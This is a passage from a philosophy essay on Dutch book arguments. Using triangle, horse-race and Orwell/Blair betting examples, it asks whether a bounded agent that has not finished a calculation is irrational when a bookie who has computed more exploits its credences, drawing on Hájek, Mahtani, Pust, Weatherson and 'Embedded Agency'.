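On the logical reading, a loss is guaranteed if it occurs in every logically possible world. Here we count mathematics as part of logic and hold fixed what the agent knows about the legs. On the open-world reading, which follows Hacking, a loss is guaranteed if it occurs in every world the agent has not yet ruled out. On the budget reading, a loss is guaranteed if a bookie who starts with the agent's information can prove within a stated computing budget, say one minute with a pencil, that the bets will lose.

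We can try these readings on both triangle books, on the fixed horse race, and on an example adapted from Anna Mahtani's paper *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. "George Orwell" was the pen name of Eric Blair. Someone who has heard both names but doesn't know that they belong to the same man may sell, for $0.70, a bet that pays $1 if they do.

| The agent's loss | In every logically possible world? | In every world open to the agent? | Provable with a pencil in one minute? |
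|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 on the three triangle bets bought for $1.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $0.60 on the bet on 985, sold for $0.40 | Yes | No | Yes, but not for forty-digit legs if there is no shortcut |
| $0.60 on the favourite in a fixed race | No | No | No |
| $0.30 on the bet that Orwell was Blair | No, although it occurs in every world that could have existed | No | No |

On every reading, the three bets bought for $1.10 are a sure loss and the bet on the race is not. The dispute is about the bet on 985, which is a sure loss on some readings but not on others.

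The charge of irrationality has to rest on what the agent could have found out by thinking, not just on the fact that the third side could not have been any other length. Orwell could not have been anyone but Blair either, but the person who sold that bet needed a biography to find this out, and no amount of thinking would have helped. Hájek (2008), in a survey titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, makes the same point about Hesperus and Phosphorus, two old names for Venus, and says that rationality may even require a person to be less than certain that they are the same. The same reasoning applies to water and H2O.

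### Has the bookie used inside information?

The bookie in the triangle example meets the usual condition that he knows no more than the agent about matters of fact. He started with the same two leg lengths and did more arithmetic than the agent, without measuring the third side or hearing its length from anyone.

Hájek points out that the argument doesn't need this condition. A "bumbling idiot" could accidentally sell you bets that are certain to lose. And knowing the winner, as in the fixed race, doesn't make a loss sure. So whether a loss is sure doesn't depend on what the bookie knows. A bookie who picked the bet on 985 at random would take the same $0.60. The complaint about inside information therefore can't show that the loss on 985 was avoidable at that price. At most it shows that the agent was not at fault for being open to the loss, and even that requires a reason to treat a finished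 calculation as inside information.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares probability to a pair of scales, with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms. No real agent knows the whole tree, so "someone who has explored other parts of the tree can Dutch-book you". On this picture, the bookie and the agent begin with the same beliefs, but the bookie has followed a branch that the agent hasn't. The agent can't see what is at the end of that branch, just as it can't see inside a locked stable, and it would pay for either piece of information.

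The survey also describes an agent that knows the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, but can work out only very roughly what follows from them. Suppose the laws are deterministic and the agent bets on horse races. The winner of every race follows from what the agent already knows, just as 985 follows from the lengths of the triangle's legs. A bookie who had finished the calculation would win every bet without having observed anything the agent hadn't. If losing to someone who has only computed more were always a sign of irrationality, the agent would be irrational whenever it backed the wrong horse, which is hard to believe.

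The agent, however, already had all the information it needed to find the third side. Someone who studies a company's published accounts more carefully than other investors has an advantage over them without being an insider. Likewise, the bookie used only information that the agent also had.

That seems right about the word "insider", but it doesn't follow that the agent was irrational. An investor who sells shares to a better analyst has not necessarily reasoned badly. We would call the investor careless if the important figure was on the first page of the accounts, but unlucky if finding it would have taken a month of work. The same distinction separates a triangle that the agent could settle by checking which candidate is odd from one that would take it hours.

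We often can't separate ignorance of facts from ignorance of what our beliefs imply. To use evidence for or against a hypothesis, we have to know what the hypothesis predicts, and *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that hasn't worked this out doesn't know how much credit to give the hypothesis. Someone might know every horse's past times and have a theory of how the weather affects them, but not have calculated what the theory predicts for today's race. If they lose a bet to someone who has done the calculation, they lacked both a fact about the future and a consequence of their own beliefs. To excuse one kind of ignorance and condemn the other, we would have to decide how much of the loss to attribute to each.

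### Hiding the dictionary from the bookie

Mahtani (2015) observes in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that the information we allow the imaginary bookie reflects what we already think is relevant to coherence. If she is right, we can't find out whether the agent is coherent by complaining that the bookie has inside information, because we need a view about coherence to decide what the bookie may know.

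In her own proposal, the bookie sees a spreadsheet of the agent's claims and credences and may know any fact about the world, but the only words he understands in the claims are logical ones such as "and", "not" and "all". The agent is incoherent only if some set of bets that it considers fair would lose money under every interpretation of the other words. A tip about the race is useless to this bookie, because he can't tell which horse a bet refers to. Knowing that the third side is 985 doesn't help him either, because he can't tell that "985" stands for that number.

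Under this test, the three bets bought for $1.10 are not a Dutch book by themselves, because some interpretations make all three claims true, and the agent then collects $3 and gains $1.90. But the agent is also certain that exactly one claim is true, so it will pay $2 for two more bets that each pay $1 if that is the case. The five bets cost $3.10 in total. They return $3 if exactly one claim is true ($1 from the original bets and $2 from the extra ones) or if all three are true ($3 from the original bets), and less if two or none are true. The agent loses at least $0.10 under every interpretation, so it is incoherent.

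Whether an agent with prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 is coherent depends on what else the agent has priced. If the spreadsheet contains only the three lengths and the claim that exactly one is right, the agent is coherent. But suppose the agent also prices at $1 one long claim that states the lengths of the legs, Pythagoras's theorem and the basic rules of arithmetic. The claim that the third side is 985 follows from the long claim by logical form alone. The bookie sells the agent a bet on the long claim for $1 and buys the bet on 985 for $0.40. The agent then loses at least $0.60 whatever the words mean. Mahtani's test therefore still requires agents to see every logical consequence of the claims they are certain of, however long the proof.

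Mahtani designed the test to avoid a different problem. Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only a credence of 0.8 that this is her credence. A bookie who can see her credences buys a $1 bet from her on the claim about her own credence for $0.80, and she is certain to lose $0.20. Mahtani thinks Charlotte may still be coherent, since a person doesn't have to be certain of every truth about herself. Without a dictionary, the bookie can't tell that the claim is about Charlotte's credences, so he can't be sure of winning.

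Pust (2021) replies in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* that logical form is too narrow a standard. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal, but this depends on the meaning of "taller". Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in the first two claims together and only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Cal. A bookie can sell them a bet on the first two for $0.40 and buy one on the last for $0.20, and they will lose at least $0.20. This looks like as clear a mistake as any in formal logic, though a bookie would have to know what "taller" means to spot it.

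Pust proposes that a Dutch book reveals a failure of rationality that someone could discern without evidence about the world outside the agent's credences. By this standard, both triangle books reveal a failure, but the bets on the race and on Orwell don't. This agrees with Smithies, but "could discern" needs the same clarification as "guaranteed", since the agent may not have time to work out the third side. Pust can set such limits aside because he is describing ideal rationality, so his proposal gives no new argument against someone who thinks the limits matter.

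In her later paper, Mahtani concludes that Dutch book arguments can't justify any principle of rationality, because "guaranteed" has too many possible meanings. If an agent is irrational whenever its bets are sure to lose on at least one reading of that word, then everyone who isn't omniscient is irrational, because on one possible reading only the actual world counts. If we require a sure loss on every possible reading, nobody is irrational. We could define a separate sense of "irrational" for each reading, but we would then learn very little from hearing that an agent is irrational. The remaining option is to choose the reading on which the right agents count as irrational, which assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

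In the debate about the triangle, people can adopt the logical reading if they already think the agent was irrational, and the open-world reading if they don't. The $0.60 loss doesn't show who is right, so the reasons have to come from elsewhere, such as Smithies's thought experiment about the demon or Pettigrew's claim that we should judge a choice from the agent's own perspective. Mahtani would add that my three readings were chosen arbitrarily, so even the ten-cent loss, which is sure on all three, would not prove the agent irrational.

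### Sure losses that good reasoning can't prevent

Weatherson's unfinished draft *Dutch Books and Infinity* (2005) describes someone who has heard from a generally trustworthy source that a certain claim is false. The claim is in fact a logical truth, but far too complicated for them to prove. It would be irrational for them to believe it firmly, although any credence below 1 exposes them to a sure loss. Weatherson is willing to call such a person incoherent in a sense, but says that "incoherence is not necessarily a rational failing".

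Suppose the agent has a triangle with forty-digit legs and no known shortcut, and a reliable mathematician mistakenly tells it that the middle candidate is wrong. The agent lowers its price for that candidate from $0.40 to $0.05. If it sells a bet at the new price, it is certain to lose $0.95 instead of $0.60. Following the advice made the loss larger, but ignoring it would have been worse reasoning. This defence is stronger than saying the agent didn't know the answer, because the agent has a positive reason for its price. The defence is much weaker for the triangle with legs of 696 and 697, where the agent could check the advice in seconds.

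Hájek raises a more general difficulty. Warning people that they will lose money if they break a rule gives them no reason to follow it if those who follow it will lose money too. He compares this to recommending a rule because everyone who breaks it will eventually die. The usual Dutch book argument escapes this objection because coherent prices do protect an agent. But *Embedded Agency* derives from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no program can assign probabilities that are consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. So if a book may rely on any mathematical truth, every agent that runs on a computer will have some prices that a bookie who knew more mathematics could exploit. Being open to *some* answer-dependent book therefore can't distinguish good reasoners from bad ones, although the agent could have avoided this particular book by squaring two numbers.

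Some objections to Dutch book arguments do not help defend the agent with the triangle. Hájek reports an example in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth taking, whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all she is expelled. The example suggests that a rational agent can accept an infinite series of bets that together are sure to lose. The agent with the triangle sold only one bet, so this objection does not apply.

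Hájek's point that the same prices could bring a sure gain does not help either. Someone who knew the third side could sell the agent the bet on 985 for $0.40, giving it a gain of $0.60. But an agent that has finished the calculation would also buy at that price and would never sell at it, so it can make the same gain without being open to the loss.

### Two values for the same thing

Ramsey and Armendt held that a Dutch book is only a dramatic way of showing that an agent values one thing in two ways. Given the legs, a $1 bet on 985 is guaranteed to pay a dollar, but the agent values the bet at $0.40 and a dollar at $1. On this view, whether the agent has valued one thing in two ways depends on whether the bet and the dollar count as the same thing.

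Brian Skyrms, who also defends this reading, says that an incoherent agent gives an option different odds under descriptions that are equivalent by "the underlying Boolean logic", the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Boolean logic doesn't connect 985 with the legs, so by that standard the agent has valued two different things. Hájek thinks the matter is less clear. Two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, and he asks whether failing to see that they are equivalent is inconsistency, a sin of commission, or a lack of logical omniscience, a sin of omission. He adds that the distinction may not matter if ideal rationality forbids both.

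The distinction matters for an agent that isn't ideal. The agent that pays $1.10 for the three bets can see that it is overpaying for a dollar. The agent that sells the bet on 985 for $0.40 hasn't finished a computation, and its valuations don't conflict by any standard it can yet apply. The reading based on valuations explains what is wrong with the first agent without relying on the loss, so it avoids many of the doubts about what "guaranteed" means, but this explanation doesn't extend to the second agent.

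The charge against the first agent needs an extra assumption, which Hájek calls the package principle. It says that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. Weatherson points out that this isn't true of goods in general, since cream may be worth more to someone who already has strawberries. Some critics of the laws of probability say that bets can work in the same way even for an agent that cares only about money. An agent that priced the lengths at $0.40, $0.40 and $0.30 could use this defence if it would pay only $0.20 for the third bet once it held the other two, and so $1 for all three. The defence fails if the agent really would pay $1.10 for bets that it knows are worth exactly $1 together. The package principle is irrelevant to the sale of the bet on 985, which involves only one bet.

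### Does refusing to bet help?

Weatherson quotes the writer Damon Runyon's advice about a stranger who offers to bet that he can make the jack of spades jump out of a sealed deck and squirt cider in your ear. Runyon advises refusing the bet, because you will end up with an earful of cider. An agent that follows this advice can keep its money whatever its credences are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that refusing to bet is irrelevant if the fault lies in the agent's valuations. An agent that considers the three bets worth $1.10 but declines to buy them saves $0.10 and still values a dollar at $1.10. Refusing to sell the bet on 985 saves $0.60 but leaves the agent's credence at 0.4. Smithies would find that credence less than ideal whether or not the agent bets, and Pettigrew would find it acceptable either way.

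If the agent instead refuses because the stranger's offer has raised its credence in 985, it has corrected its valuation as well as protected its money.

Refusing every risk protects an agent completely from Dutch books, but it also means passing up very favorable bets. As Weatherson observes, nobody can guarantee a Dutch book against an agent that prefers one option to another only when the first is better in every case. Such an agent does not prefer buying the bet on 985 for one cent to declining it, even if its credence of 0.4 makes the bet worth forty cents. It could go further and form no credences about the three lengths at all. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is doubtful that this would be more rational than having a credence that takes incomplete evidence into account. For example, an agent that has ruled out 986 but can't decide between 984 and 985 has learned something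 that its credences should reflect.
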